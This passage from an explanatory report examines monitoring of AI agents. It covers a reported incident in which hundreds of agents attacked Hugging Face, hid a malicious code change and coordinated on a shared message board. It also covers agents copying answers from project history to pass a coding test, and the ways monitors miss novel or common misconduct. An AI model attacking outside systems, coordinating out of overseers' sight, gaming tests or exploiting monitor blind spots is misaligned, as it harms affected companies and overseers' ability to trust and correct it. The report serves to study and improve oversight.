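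OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents' reasoning was explicit, but the company developed its searches after learning what to look for. METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards, so it provides no independent check of the claim.

METR's own work gives some reason to doubt AI severity ratings. The investigators had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, and these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One failed to make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. When the investigators asked another to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt,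 one of the investigators, as saying that the AI analysis was often wrong or missing key details, and cites this as a reason to doubt chain-of-thought monitoring. The comparison is imperfect, because reconstructing an attack by hundreds of agents is much harder than flagging one suspicious session, but underestimating severity would still be a serious fault in a system that pages people only for the worst alerts.

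### Real incidents as calibration data

The July incidents gave OpenAI real examples of serious misconduct, which its coding monitor had lacked at the highest severity level. OpenAI has built evaluations from the failures of its long-running model. It reports that improving a model's results on these evaluations also led to safer behavior in actual use, which is better evidence than higher scores alone.

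A useful next test would be to run the March version of the coding monitor, unchanged, on the July transcripts to see what severity it assigns to real attacks that its developers had not anticipated. The 700 agents shared one message board and often copied one another's methods, so flagging all of them would be closer to one success than to 700 independent ones.

The known incidents are also a selected sample. Hugging Face discovered the attack and disclosed it before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. Misconduct that harms no outside company is less likely to be discovered, so recall will probably be higher on known incidents than on all incidents.

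Training a monitor on past incidents may not help it detect new kinds of incident. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 constructed examples of misconduct, each paired with a harmless answer to the same request. Monitors that missed fewer bad answers generally raised more false alarms. The researchers then trained a small model on 153,581 other examples. Its gains on misconduct similar to its training data didn't reliably carry over to unfamiliar strategies. A larger monitor might generalize better.

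### Looking for behavior that nobody has described

A monitor with a list of categories can miss behavior that fits none of them. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from a coding test in which some agents copied the correct answer from the project's history. When shown such an action, the model Claude Opus 4.6 labeled it "a routine investigation step". The model identified the problem only after receiving a report that described the trick.

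Their tool, Hodoscope, helps people search without a list:

1. A language model summarizes each action and leaves out details of the particular task.
2. The software places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
3. It compares groups of trajectories, such as those from different models. At each point *x* of the map, it subtracts the average density of the other groups' actions from the density of group *g*:

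   Δ(x) = f_g(x) − average of f(x) over the other groups.

4. A person inspects examples from the areas where this difference is large and decides whether the behavior is a problem.

The tool revealed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite deleted code. Several models had been able to recover the original code from the project's history. After the organizers removed that history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%.

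In three tests, the first confirmed misconduct appeared at average positions of 1, 4 and 3 among the actions Hodoscope selected for review, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. Zhong and colleagues also added descriptions of their findings to AI judges' instructions, which made weaker judges up to 6.5 percentage points more likely to rank a bad action above a good one.

Hodoscope doesn't estimate recall, and its creators deliberately don't evaluate it that way. It is also better suited to common misconduct than to the rarest kind. In every test, a reviewer working in random order found a bad action within the first 100 or so actions, so bad actions were fairly frequent. A single dangerous trajectory among 10 million would hardly change the density anywhere on the map.

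Use of the July message board might have been common enough to stand out. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the experiments used it, or between 1% and 12%. But the method finds only differences between groups, and agents had been leaving each other messages this way since May, so comparing July's agents with June's could have made the behavior look normal.
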